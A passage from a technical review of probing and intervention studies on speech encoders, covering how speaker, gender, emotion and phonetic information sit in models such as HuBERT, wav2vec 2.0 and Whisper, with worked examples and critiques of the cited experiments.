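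The examples are more convincing than the ratio. For "Go to hell!", Chroma answered "angry" in all seven styles, and Qwen2-Audio answered "angry" or "disgusted" in six. Both models called a weather forecast neutral in every style, but Qwen2.5-Omni recognised the whispered version. Across the dataset, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the same answer in all styles for 0.59% of sentences, compared with 30.5% for Qwen2-Audio.

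Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to training, since Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to generate speech. This is plausible, because a model that generates speech has to account for how it sounds. But the two models also differ in their projectors and language models, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

### Does one failed training run show that style and content are inseparable?

Koduru and colleagues retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector adversarially to make the model's answers depend more on the voice. One linear classifier predicted the speaking style from the projector's output, and another predicted which of 20 text clusters the sentence belonged to. Training adjusted the projector to improve the style predictions and, by reversing the training signal, to worsen the cluster predictions. The rest of the model stayed frozen.

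Answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 18.0%, and from 17.4% to 0.4% on laughing speech, while the leakage ratio barely changed. Koduru and colleagues conclude that style and content are linearly entangled in the encoder and that therefore no linear projector can separate them.

Two properties that affect the same activations can still be linearly separable. For example, if style s and content c produce two activations, s + c and c, subtracting the second from the first gives s. A linear map fails to separate style from content only when the directions for style lie within those for content, and this experiment didn't test for that.

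The intermediate results, however, suggest that the linear projector may have separated style from the text clusters rather well. The style classifier reached 93.3% on validation clips, while the content classifier scored only 14% to 22%. Koduru and colleagues compare the content score with a chance level of 5%, but if the largest cluster held 15% of the sentences, the majority-class baseline would be 15%. The 93.3% isn't comparable with the earlier 78.5%, because the data was split by clip and the same speakers appeared in training and validation.

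A more likely reason for the poor answers is that the frozen language model had been trained on the old projector's output. The new training included no task that required sensible text, so the projector's output could change into a form the language model had never received. Adding such a task, or retraining the language model along with the projector, would test this explanation.

### From acted speech to real calls

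All of these probing results come from people performing an emotion or style on request or in response to a set procedure, except those on television dialogue, which is also acted. *SpeechCraft* (2024) notes that emotional recordings made for speech synthesis are mostly acted and very different from everyday speech, and that datasets don't agree on their emotion categories. The mismatched categories complicate cross-corpus tests, because a probe trained on "default" and "confused" has no obvious correct output for "bored" speech.

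*Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) tests for a single state, frustration, in calls between patients and a clinical voice agent. Its classifiers were trained on acted speech, using features from one middle layer of a frozen WavLM Base+, pooled over each speaking turn. The layer and settings were chosen without using the real calls. The best classifier scored 70.0% on the clinical turns, compared with 58.0% for one that used only the number of words and 52.7% for one that used only duration.

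Something the classifiers learned from acted voices therefore carried over to real callers. But the best classifier was nonlinear, and its 12-point lead over word count may be partly luck, because the clinical set has only 30 calls. Every classifier also scored 6.1 to 11.3 points lower on the calls than on new acted speech.

Training on acted speech that had passed through a simulated telephone line left the drop as large as before, so telephone sound wasn't the reason for it. Actors may exaggerate frustration or show it in ways that callers don't. The labels also differ, because actors are told which emotion to express, while someone else has to judge whether a caller is frustrated.

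## How much of the representation the decoded information occupies

A linear probe can identify the speaker almost perfectly even when differences between speakers account for very little of the variance in an encoder's activations. The probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the speakers are relative to the noise along a well-chosen direction. Variation in other directions can therefore reduce the speakers' share of the total variance without making the probe less accurate.

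Suppose each frame has only two activations. The first follows the speech sound and has a standard deviation of 10. The second is +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. If each of them supplies half the frames, the variance divides up like this:

| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sound | 100 | 98.9% |
| Speaker | 1 | 1.0% |
| Noise in the second activation | 0.16 | 0.2% |

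A probe can give the first activation zero weight and put its boundary at zero on the second. Each speaker's mean is then 2.5 standard deviations from the boundary, so with normally distributed noise the probe identifies the speaker correctly 99.4% of the time.

Information can also account for a sizeable share of the variance and still be hard to decode. If the two speakers differed only in the first activation, with one shifting it by +5 and the other by −5, the difference between them would account for 20% of that activation's variance (25 out of 125), but the best boundary would identify the speaker correctly only 69% of the time.

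### Averaging by speaker and by phone

In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) looked for the directions that encode speakers and those that encode phones, or speech sounds. They studied two kinds of self-supervised model that process speech in order and learn to predict upcoming frames. APC predicts the content of the frame directly, while CPC picks the frame out from distractors by the same speaker, much as wav2vec 2.0 does. The larger of their two CPC models, CPC-big, produces a vector of 512 numbers every 10 milliseconds.

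They ran LibriSpeech's dev-clean set, which has about eight minutes of speech from each of 40 readers, through each model. An automatic aligner labelled each frame with one of 39 phones. They then averaged all the frames from each speaker, giving 40 vectors, and all the frames of each phone, giving 39. Differences between phones mostly cancel in a speaker's average, because it covers nearly every phone, and differences between speakers mostly cancel in a phone's average.

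Next, they applied principal component analysis to each set of averages. This method finds the direction along which the averages vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The leading directions of the speaker averages span a speaker subspace, and those of the phone averages span a phone subspace.

Liu and colleagues compared speaker and phone directions using the absolute dot product of unit vectors, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. For each of the top 20 speaker directions in CPC-big, they found the most similar phone direction. These similarities averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26, so they describe the two subspaces as nearly orthogonal.

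The similarity between speaker and phone directions needs a benchmark, because almost any two directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the directions were random, the best match among 39 would have a similarity of about 0.11. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, so an untrained network is a fairer comparison. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first two speaker and phone directions are very strongly aligned in an untrained CPC model, so training does seem to separate them.

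Liu and colleagues also averaged the frames for each combination of speaker and phone. Ten of the 13 leading directions of these averages matched only phone directions, and the 13th matched only a speaker direction. The other two matched both, and separated men from women as well as some phones. The data has about as many speakers as phones, yet differences between phones account for much more of the variance.

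### Projecting the speaker directions out

If speaker and phone information lie at right angles, deleting one should leave the other intact. For a frame vector z and a speaker direction v of length 1, Liu and colleagues computed

z′ = z − (zᵀv) v

If z is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then zᵀv is 2 and z′ is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v. They repeated the step for all 40 speaker directions. For comparison, they tried centring, which subtracts each speaker's average from that speaker's frames. They then trained linear probes on single frames from half of each speaker's recordings and tested them on the other half.

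| Model | Error | Original | Centred | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big | Speaker | 0.45% | 76.07% | 82.30% |
| CPC-big | Phone | 25.18% | 25.19% | 25.37% |
| CPC-small | Speaker | 10.21% | 67.08% | 84.69% |
| CPC-small | Phone | 36.47% | 36.11% | 37.20% |
| APC | Speaker | 15.47% | 83.02% | 85.47% |
| APC | Phone | 36.29% | 36.15% | 36.75% |

In CPC-big, a projection that removes the main directions used by the speaker probe raises that probe's error from near zero to four frames in five, but raises phone error by only 0.19 points. A phone probe makes little use of those directions.

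The probe still correctly classifies the speaker for 17.7% of frames, seven times the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting 82.3% error as close to 100%. The above-chance accuracy is surprising because centring and projection each give every speaker the same average frame, and with equal averages no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss than guessing.

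A linear probe can still score above chance when two speakers have the same average. Suppose that along some direction 80% of Anna's frames are at +1 and 20% at −4, while 80% of Ben's are at −1 and 20% at +4. Both speakers average zero, but a boundary at zero classifies 80% of the frames correctly. Training on cross-entropy would be unlikely to find that boundary, so the remaining accuracy may have a simpler cause. Liu and colleagues left silent frames out of their analysis of the directions. If the speaker probe's data included them, the background sound in a reader's pauses could have helped the probe identify the reader.

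The projection also improved results on the ABX test, which involves no trained probe. In this test, a three-phone sequence such as "aba" has to be closer to another "aba" than to an "apa". When the matching sequences came from different speakers, CPC-big's error fell from 4.11% to 3.77%. The distance used in the test adds up differences in every direction, including those due to the voice, so removing speaker directions can lower the error. Removing them doesn't help a linear probe, because it can already give those directions zero weight.

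Projecting out speaker directions removes less speaker information when the directions come from other people's speech. Liu and colleagues computed new directions from 251 other LibriSpeech readers, projected 57 of these directions out of CPC-big's activations for the original 40 readers, and retrained the probe. Its error was 65.5%, so it was right on 34.5% of frames, about twice as often as when the directions came from the 40 readers themselves. Subtracting each recording's average removed slightly more speaker information, with an error of 69.0%. Projecting out more than about 50 directions removed little further speaker information and began to harm the ABX results, which suggests that the lower-ranked directions were specific to the 251 training speakers.

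### A voice is more than an offset

Subtracting an average assumes that a voice shifts every frame by the same amount. In *LinearVC*, Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a shift can convert one voice into another. They took frames from layer 6 of WavLM Large, paired each frame of the source speaker with the most similar frame of the target speaker, and fitted a linear map between them. A separate network turned the mapped frames back into sound. They judged the result by the equal error rate of a verification system that had to tell converted speech from the target speaker's real speech, where 50% would be a perfect imitation.

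| Permitted map | Equal error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Rotation and reflection | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Any linear map | 31.8% | 5.4% |

A shift changed the voice audibly but hardly imitated the target. Rotation imitated it much better, and the words stayed intelligible in all three cases (the word error rate on the original speech was 4.1%). Voices in WavLM therefore differ both in the average and in how the phones are arranged around it.

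A linear probe can miss this second kind of difference completely. Suppose two phones are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) when Anna speaks, and are rotated by 90 degrees to (0, 1) and (0, −1) when Ben speaks. Both speakers average (0, 0), and their four points form the XOR pattern, which an MLP probe could separate but a linear probe could not. If CPC-big resembles WavLM in this respect, the 82% error after projection shows how little a linear probe can recover, and a more powerful probe might recover more.

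Kamper and colleagues also split the activations explicitly. They approximated the aligned frames of speaker k as

X_k ≈ C S_k

where C is a description of the content that all speakers share and S_k is a linear map specific to the speaker. With only 16 dimensions, the resynthesised speech had a character error rate below 4%, but a good imitation of the target voice took about 100. The content subspace also depends somewhat on whose speech goes into the calculation. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* offers a bound on this: the 2026 paper proves that one part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K as the number of speakers K grows. Another part of the bound doesn't shrink with K.

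Some properties, such as pitch, appear in both the speaker and content parts of such a split. In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) found that the speaker dimension with the most variance is strongly related to pitch and gender, but that pitch also correlates with the twelfth content dimension (R² = 0.375). They attribute the link with the speaker dimension to a speaker's average pitch, and the link with the content dimension to changes in pitch within a sentence. Removing everything related to pitch would therefore also remove part of the intonation.

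Other linear methods also leave much of the speaker information in place. In *Eta-WavLM* (2025), Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues used linear regression to predict WavLM's frame-level activations from a speaker embedding, and kept only the residual. A classifier choosing among ten speakers was right 82.3% of the time on the original activations and 55.7% of the time on the residual. That is still far above the 10% expected from guessing, although they call the residual speaker-independent.

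Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five ways of estimating a subspace, including Liu and colleagues' method. They measured how well a probe performs on the subspace (retention) and on what remains after the subspace is removed (leakage). In HuBERT, several methods found a subspace that contained the phone information but little speaker information. No method found a compact subspace that contained the speaker information of new speakers.

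Experiments on gender in the language model BERT showed that two different subspaces can each support an accurate probe. This happens when information is redundant. If two activations both carry the speaker's gender, a probe can succeed with either one, even after the other is removed. A probe's weights therefore identify one sufficient set of directions, and there may be others.

### Other models, tones and neighbouring sounds

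Mohamed and colleagues developed the cumulative residual variance, a single score for how orthogonal the speaker and phone directions are. They remove the speaker directions one at a time, largest first, and record the share of variance among the phone averages that remains. The score is the area under the curve that plots this share against the share of speaker variance removed. Alignment between a speaker direction and a phone direction therefore lowers the score more when both are large than when both are small.

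Suppose the phone averages have 90% of their variance along direction A and 10% along direction B, and the speaker averages have the reverse. Removing B takes away 90% of the speaker variance and leaves 90% of the phone variance, and removing A as well leaves none. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the speaker averages also had 90% of their variance along A, the score would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In both cases speakers and phones occupy the same plane. A high score therefore shows that the main speaker and phone directions differ, but the two subspaces may still overlap.

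All six trained models in the study, including HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, scored high. Across models and layers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the accuracy of a phone probe. That accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94, with how evenly the phone averages spread over their dimensions, although this figure includes untrained models, which do badly on both measures. Within single trained models, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.90. For speakers, geometry correlated only weakly with probe accuracy, so orthogonality to the phones is a poor predictor of how well a probe will identify speakers.

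Liu and colleagues suggested that a model separates speakers from phones because the two vary independently in speech. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, tested this idea on lexical tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin. They used wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese, and tested each on all four languages and Thai. Phones and speakers were largely orthogonal in every combination of model and test language. Tones and speakers were less orthogonal, which makes sense because both affect pitch.

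Tones and phones were most orthogonal in Mandarin, less in Vietnamese and least in Thai. Statistical dependence between tones and phones in the test recordings increased in the same order. On a scale from 0 (independence) to 1 (complete dependence), it was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai for consonants at the end of a syllable. This agrees with the hypothesis, but three languages would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The averaging alone could also produce the pattern. If a tone occurs mostly in syllables that end in "k", its average will include many frames influenced by "k", and the tone and phone directions will move closer together.

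Emotion directions can also partly reflect the speakers' voices. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed them in a model that listens and speaks at the same time, using ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from using the same speakers for both. When the directions came from separate halves of the speakers, the two "angry" directions had a similarity of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" had a similarity of 0.60. A direction computed from angry clips may therefore reflect excitement as much as anger. "Sad" was much more distinct, with a similarity to itself 0.58 higher than its similarity to the closest other emotion.

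A single frame also carries information about the sounds around it. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took frames from the centre of phones and averaged those that followed a voiced phone, such as "b", separately from those that followed an unvoiced phone, such as "p". The difference between the two averages gives a direction for "the previous phone is voiced". They did the same for the current phone, the next phone and the phones two positions away. Directions for different positions were nearly at right angles to each other, so the model can represent a voiced phone followed by an unvoiced one differently from the reverse order.

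The vectors became shorter with distance from the current phone. Two positions away, adding and subtracting vectors no longer predicted a frame's representation, but the directions still showed the same relations between features, such as the opposition between high and low vowels. Here too, information can occupy a small part of the activations and still have its own direction.

### Predicting the activations from known properties

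None of these studies measures how much of the activations a property accounts for when other properties are considered too. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the activations from a list of known properties.

For each frame, a vector y lists its properties in five sets:

- 25 acoustic measurements, such as pitch and loudness
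- the probability of each phone
- the speaker's identity, with one column per speaker
- the grammatical role of the word
- a 100-number description of the word itself

Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, predicts the activations x as x̂ = By + c. The measure of failure is the unexplained variance on test data,

UV = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation vector. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for one no better than the average. Shen and colleagues then remove one set of properties, fit the regression again, and take the increase in UV as that set's contribution beyond the others.

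In the example with Anna and Ben, suppose the phone labels explain 80 of the 100 units of variance in the first activation. With both properties, the regression leaves 20.16 of the 101.16 units unexplained, so UV is 0.20. Removing only the speaker labels from the regression raises UV to 0.21, and removing only the phone labels raises it to 0.99. The speaker labels therefore contribute one percentage point and the phone labels 79, although a linear probe identifies the speaker with 99.4% accuracy.

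Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast in wav2vec 2.0 Base, using about 230,000 frames from 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with the same speakers in the training and test sets. Ordinary linear probes on single frames identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at layer 12 and the phone with 70.3% at layer 9, counting every class equally. But removing the speaker labels from the encoding probe raised UV less than removing either the phone probabilities or the acoustic measurements. The same was true of a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech, where the speaker labels contributed even less.

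A version fine-tuned to identify speakers gave the opposite result. In its last four layers, the full regression explained most of the variance, and removing the speaker labels brought UV close to 1. Removing the phone probabilities made almost no difference, yet an ordinary probe could decode phones from these layers well above the baseline.

Fine-tuning may also explain a disagreement about speaker accuracy. Mohamed and colleagues found that speakers were especially hard to decode from the later layers of wav2vec 2.0, while Shen and colleagues got their best score from the last layer. Mohamed and colleagues call their model "base-960h", which Shen and colleagues list as the version fine-tuned for transcription. Shen and colleagues also saw speaker accuracy fall towards the last layer of that version.

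### What the share of variance leaves out

A property's share of the variance depends on the scale of the activations. If the second activation in the example were ten times as large, the speaker's share would rise from 1% to 46%, but a linear probe would do exactly as well as before. The next layer can also multiply a small activation by a large weight, so a property with a small share of the variance may still have a large effect on the output.

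The regression is linear and has one column per speaker, so it can only add a fixed vector to every frame from a given speaker. This captures the shift but not the rotation in the experiments of Kamper and colleagues, so the regression probably underestimates the speaker's contribution. The fixed vector can also include the effects of the speaker's microphone and room, which would raise the estimate.

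Removing one set at a time attributes shared variance to neither set. For example, the speaker labels and the acoustic measurements can both predict part of a frame's pitch, so when one set is removed, the other still predicts that part. Shen and colleagues checked for overlap by predicting the speaker from the acoustic measurements of a single frame. The accuracy was 6.1%, against a baseline of about 0.4%, and they conclude that these measurements contain almost nothing about the speaker. The reverse prediction matters more here, because knowing which of the 251 people is speaking narrows down the pitch considerably, even though one frame's pitch can't identify the speaker. Shen and colleagues also removed pairs of sets together, and any increase in UV beyond the sum of the two separate increases measures what the sets share. Conditional probing also controls for an overlapping property,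 but its scores for different properties aren't on a common scale.

The results also depend on which properties are included and how many numbers describe each one. When Shen and colleagues compressed the description of the word from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to about 57% of the original, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of the same property across models more than rankings of different properties within one model. The size of the description alone can't explain the speaker's small contribution, since the speaker labels use far more numbers than the acoustic measurements.

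Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe is observational. It shows that activations vary with the speaker, but not whether a recogniser uses that variation. A recogniser might not use a direction that accounts for 40% of the variance, yet depend on one that accounts for 1%.

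## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

To get from "a probe can decode gender" to "the recogniser uses gender", one needs three premises:

1. The probe responds to gender itself, and not to something that varies with it.
2. The network's later layers respond to the same directions in activation space as the probe.
3. Their response changes the transcript.

A confound such as the microphone undermines the first premise. The second can fail because the probe is trained on examples labelled by gender, while the next layer was trained on a different task. Suppose a vector has two activations, one for the speech sound and one for gender, and the next layer reads it with weights (1, 0). A probe with weights (0, 1) would decode gender perfectly, but gender would not affect the next layer. The third premise can fail even if the next layer responds to gender, because a later layer may cancel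 the effect or confine it to frames that the decoder ignores.

### Properties the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. They made similar versions with only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the full dataset.

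The table gives probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the words of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Starting word vectors | Property | Property varies in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Pretrained | Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Pretrained | Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Random | Tense | 63.8% | 63.1% |
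| Random | Subject number | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Random | Object number | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making a property useless for the task hardly changed how well a probe could decode it. Much of the probe's accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, which encoded tense and number before the networks were trained on the task.

The control is imperfect because the rules that sorted the sentences agreed with the standard probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the past-tense data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a synthetic experiment, where the networks' task was to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" had no relation to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did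 the task equally well but kept less information about the "c".

These probes had a hidden layer and the networks were not Transformers, so the numbers don't apply to speech encoders, but the reasons for the result probably do. A recogniser built on HuBERT inherits whatever HuBERT learned before training on transcripts, just as these networks inherited their word vectors. Each Transformer layer also adds an update to the vector it receives, so information about the voice stays in the vector unless a layer removes it.

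### Erasure, patching and steering

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Erasure removes the property. For two classes, let δ be the difference between the mean activations for women and for men, μ the overall mean, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. LEACE (Least Squares Concept Erasure), a widely used method, then amounts to

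x′ = x − s(x) δ, with s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The score s(x) is a linear probe. It averages exactly one unit more for women than for men, so subtracting s(x)δ gives both groups the same mean. No linear probe can then have a lower cross-entropy loss than guessing. LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change that has this effect.

If the means are (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men and the two activations are uncorrelated, then δ is (2, 0), s(x) is half the first activation, and x′ is (0, x₂). The first activation is now zero for every speaker, so if it also helped to tell two vowels apart, that information is lost too.

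Activation patching replaces part of the network's activity on one recording with its activity on another:

ã = (1 − α) a + α a_ref

Setting α = 1 replaces the activations completely. A researcher could replace one layer's activations for a man's recording with those for a woman reading the same sentence, then check whether the transcript changes. Ablation is a simpler variant that sets the activations to zero.

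Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activations, h̃ = h + αv. Usually v is the difference between two class means or the weight vector of a probe. In the earlier example with two microphones, the best probe for telling Anna from Ben subtracted twice the microphone activation, so its weights were (1, −2). Their voices differ only in the first activation, but steering along the probe's weights would also change the microphone activation, and any effect on the output might come from that change. Using the difference in means would avoid this problem only if both people had used both microphones equally often.

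| Intervention | What a changed output supports | What an unchanged output leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The removed directions matter, perhaps because of another property | The property may survive in nonlinear form |
| Patching | The component carries some difference between the recordings that affects the output | Other components may carry the same difference |
| Steering | The output is sensitive to this direction | The property may act through another direction, or the push may be too small |

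### Erasing gender from two recognisers

In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) applied LEACE to large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT fine-tuned for transcription. They erased gender from one layer's output, passed the result to the next layer, erased gender again, and continued to the top. This goes further than Liu and colleagues, who projected out speaker directions but tested the result with a phone probe rather than with the model's own output. The table shows the word error rates.

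| Test data | wav2vec 2.0, original | wav2vec 2.0, erased | HuBERT, original | HuBERT, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% | 2.07% | 2.90% |
| TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% | 19.23% | 21.57% |

Krishnan and colleagues call the effect on recognition minimal. That is fair for wav2vec 2.0, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech and 12% more on TIMIT.

Even the unchanged result for wav2vec 2.0 doesn't show that the recogniser makes no use of gender, because the erasures never fully removed gender from the early layers. Linear probes scored near chance right after each erasure, but one layer later they recovered gender almost completely. A nonlinear probe could also still decode gender from the erased activations.

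After erasure, the next layer can make gender linearly decodable again. For example, an activation might be +2 or −2 for women's frames and +0.5 or −0.5 for men's, with each value equally common within its group. Both groups then average zero. If the next layer computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the result is 2 for every woman's frame and 0.5 for every man's, so a linear probe can separate them again.

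The last two layers did not recover gender, so erasure succeeded there in the linear sense. Krishnan and colleagues trained probes on ten equally spaced frames of each recording to find out why. In the last four layers of the fine-tuned models, gender was near chance in the middle frames and easy to decode only in the first and last. A probe trained on the first frame also worked on the last, so the two frames share a gender direction. Attanasio and colleagues found a similar pattern in Whisper's last layer.

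Frames at the edges of a recording often contain silence, and erasing information there can't harm the transcript much. Without fine-tuning, gender was decodable at almost every position, so learning to transcribe seems to have removed it, at least in linear form, from the frames that carry the words. The recogniser may not use gender, or its earlier layers may use the voice to interpret the vowels and then discard that information.

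A nonlinear trace of gender in the last layer can still affect which character the model chooses. Krishnan and colleagues argue that any such trace is lost because only a linear step follows, which gives each character a score. But a linear step can preserve a nonlinear pattern, and choosing the character with the highest score is not linear. If the choice were between one character whose score was the activation from the example above and another that always scored 1, the model would choose the first in half of women's frames and in none of men's.

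The table also gives only one error rate for all speakers, so errors could have risen for women and fallen for men without changing the average. The experiment therefore doesn't test the suggestion by Attanasio and colleagues that making gender harder to extract might reduce disparities.

HuBERT may make more errors after the erasure because it uses gender information, or because the erasure also removed phonetic information that shares the same directions. Small changes at 24 successive layers can also add up to activations unlike any that occurred in training. The study has no control for this damage. One control would divide the speakers into two random groups with equal numbers of women and men, and erase that label in the same way. Another would remove random directions along which the activations vary as much as they do along the gender direction. If HuBERT's error rate rose to 2.9%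 in these tests too, gender would explain little of the increase.

Ravichander and colleagues propose that a model doesn't need a property if it keeps its accuracy while that property is suppressed, but that a loss of accuracy doesn't prove the property was important. The first inference holds only if the suppression is complete, which it wasn't in wav2vec 2.0's early layers. Even with complete suppression, a model may normally use a property it doesn't need. For example, a recogniser could use the speaker's gender when it is available and neighbouring vowels when it isn't.

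### A trained probe against an untrained answer

Researchers can also compare a probe with the model's own answers, though this may not avoid these difficulties. Glazer and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio, which they describe as using a frozen copy of Whisper's encoder, for the speaker's gender. Its answers were correct 87.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the best linear probe on the encoder. The researchers conclude that the model encodes more information than its outputs show.

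The gap between the probe's score and the model's is probably not due to chance in the choice of clips. If both scores refer to the same 500 recordings, the probe got 473 right and the model 439. McNemar's test gives its smallest value when the two never fail on the same clip. In that case they would disagree on 27 + 61 = 88 clips, and χ² would be 34²/88 = 13.1, far above the threshold of 3.84. But the test set has only 40 speakers, 20 men and 20 women according to Krishnan and colleagues. If the clips are spread evenly, each speaker has 12 or 13, so a few unusual voices could account for the whole 34-clip difference.

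A bigger problem is that the probe learned from 2,000 labelled recordings of the same kind as the test set, while the model only got a question. Labels help even if they add no information about voices. Let the model's answer depend on the score

d = logit("male") − logit("female")

and suppose d averages +3 for men and −1 for women, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The model answers "male" whenever d is above 0, which is right for 99.9% of men but only 84.1% of women, or 92.0% overall. Moving the threshold to 1, halfway between the two averages, makes it right 97.7% of the time. A few labelled clips are enough to find that threshold, and nothing inside the model has changed.

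The two numbers also come from different parts of the system. The probe's 94.6% comes from layer 25, the best of the layers tested, but the language model receives the output of the encoder's final layer. A fairer test would use the 2,000 labels to set a threshold on d and compare the result with a probe on the final layer. If a gap remained, probes on the language model's own layers could show where the information stops being accessible. Koduru and colleagues found a much wider gap for speaking style, though their scoring also disadvantaged the model.

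### Perfect accuracy on speech and non-speech

Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 non-speech recordings, focusing on those that Whisper transcribed as coherent words, and 400 recordings of speech. They trained linear probes on the decoder's activations at the final output token. The probes separated speech from non-speech with 100% accuracy in layers 10 to 28 and 99.17% in layer 31. Glazer and colleagues infer that Whisper encodes the distinction as something fundamental, even though it confidently transcribes both.

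The speech came from LibriSpeech, Common Voice and a multilingual corpus of audiobooks. The other sounds were generated white noise and clips from MUSAN, FSD50K and AudioCaps. Because no source supplied both classes, the two could differ in microphones, compression, loudness and clip length, and a probe could reach 100% accuracy by telling the collections apart rather than by detecting speech.

The text is another possible cue, because the decoder's vector at the final token depends on the words already written as well as on the audio. If Whisper tends to invent short stock phrases for noise and write long narrative sentences for audiobooks, the probe could distinguish noise from audiobooks by the text alone. In another experiment, on good and bad transcriptions, Glazer and colleagues checked that the two groups had the same distribution of text lengths, but they report no such check for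 this one. A classifier trained only on the transcripts would be a useful baseline.

Even if the probe does detect speech, it does so at the final token, after Whisper has generated the sentence, so information at that position can't have prevented it. A probe on the decoder just before the first word would show whether the information was present in time.

*Where Do AED Hallucinations Come From?*, an undated blog post, applies the test to the encoder of another recogniser. With 1,500 examples per class, linear probes scored at least 99.9% at every layer, including the first. The post takes this as strong evidence that the encoder represents the presence of speech. However, most of its non-speech examples were pure silence, which can be detected from loudness alone, and the two classes again came from different collections. The post acknowledges that a probe can't establish causality, and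 proposes pushing activations towards the non-speech side to check whether the invented text disappears while real speech is still transcribed.

A better dataset would take both classes from the same recordings, for instance by extracting stretches of speech and pauses and adding the same background sounds to both at equal total loudness. The probe would then have to work on recordings from a collection it wasn't trained on.

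### What patching changed in Whisper

Glazer and colleagues also intervened directly on Whisper's activations. They generated 700 sentences, each with an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit. Whisper transcribed the likely word in 153 of them. They then patched parts of the model with activations from white noise. Patches in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases (85%), and patches in the decoder restored it in 126 (82%). They conclude that the encoder carries information about likely meaning that can override the sound.

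The result shows that disturbing the encoder can change the choice of word. It is less clear that the patches removed an expectation. Glazer and colleagues appear to count an error as restored if a patch to any component corrected it. With two components in each of 32 encoder layers, each error has 64 chances to be corrected. If each patch had an independent 3% chance of changing a close decision between "rice" and "lice", at least one would succeed for 86% of the errors. They don't report how often the same patches spoiled words that Whisper had transcribed correctly, a comparison that would distinguish targeted corrections from random changes.

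Their experiment on repetition points to a more specific component. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. In 102 recordings prone to this, the researchers patched the decoder's cross-attention, which takes in information from the encoder. Patching it in layer 23 resolved 76% of cases, and layer 18 resolved another 13%. Patching self-attention or the feed-forward parts had no measurable effect, which suggests that not just any disturbance stops the loops. One of the 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, suppressed repetition by 78.1% on its own. That figure may be too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same recordings to find the head and to measure its effect.

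Another experiment by Glazer and colleagues shows that unfamiliar activations can make a network's output misleading. They skipped the top encoder layers and gave the decoder the output of an earlier one. From most of the lower layers, Whisper produced nothing or only punctuation. From layer 26, it transcribed "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Qwen2-Audio produced "Kids are talking by the door" from at least one layer for 390 of 400 recordings, regardless of their language. They suspect that it memorised the sentence from an emotion corpus. The words come from patterns the decoder learned in training, not from the recording, and strong erasure or steering could trigger the same kind of output.

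### Sparse autoencoders on Whisper

All of these methods need someone to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels, by computing features z from an activation vector h and rebuilding the vector from the few that stay active:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

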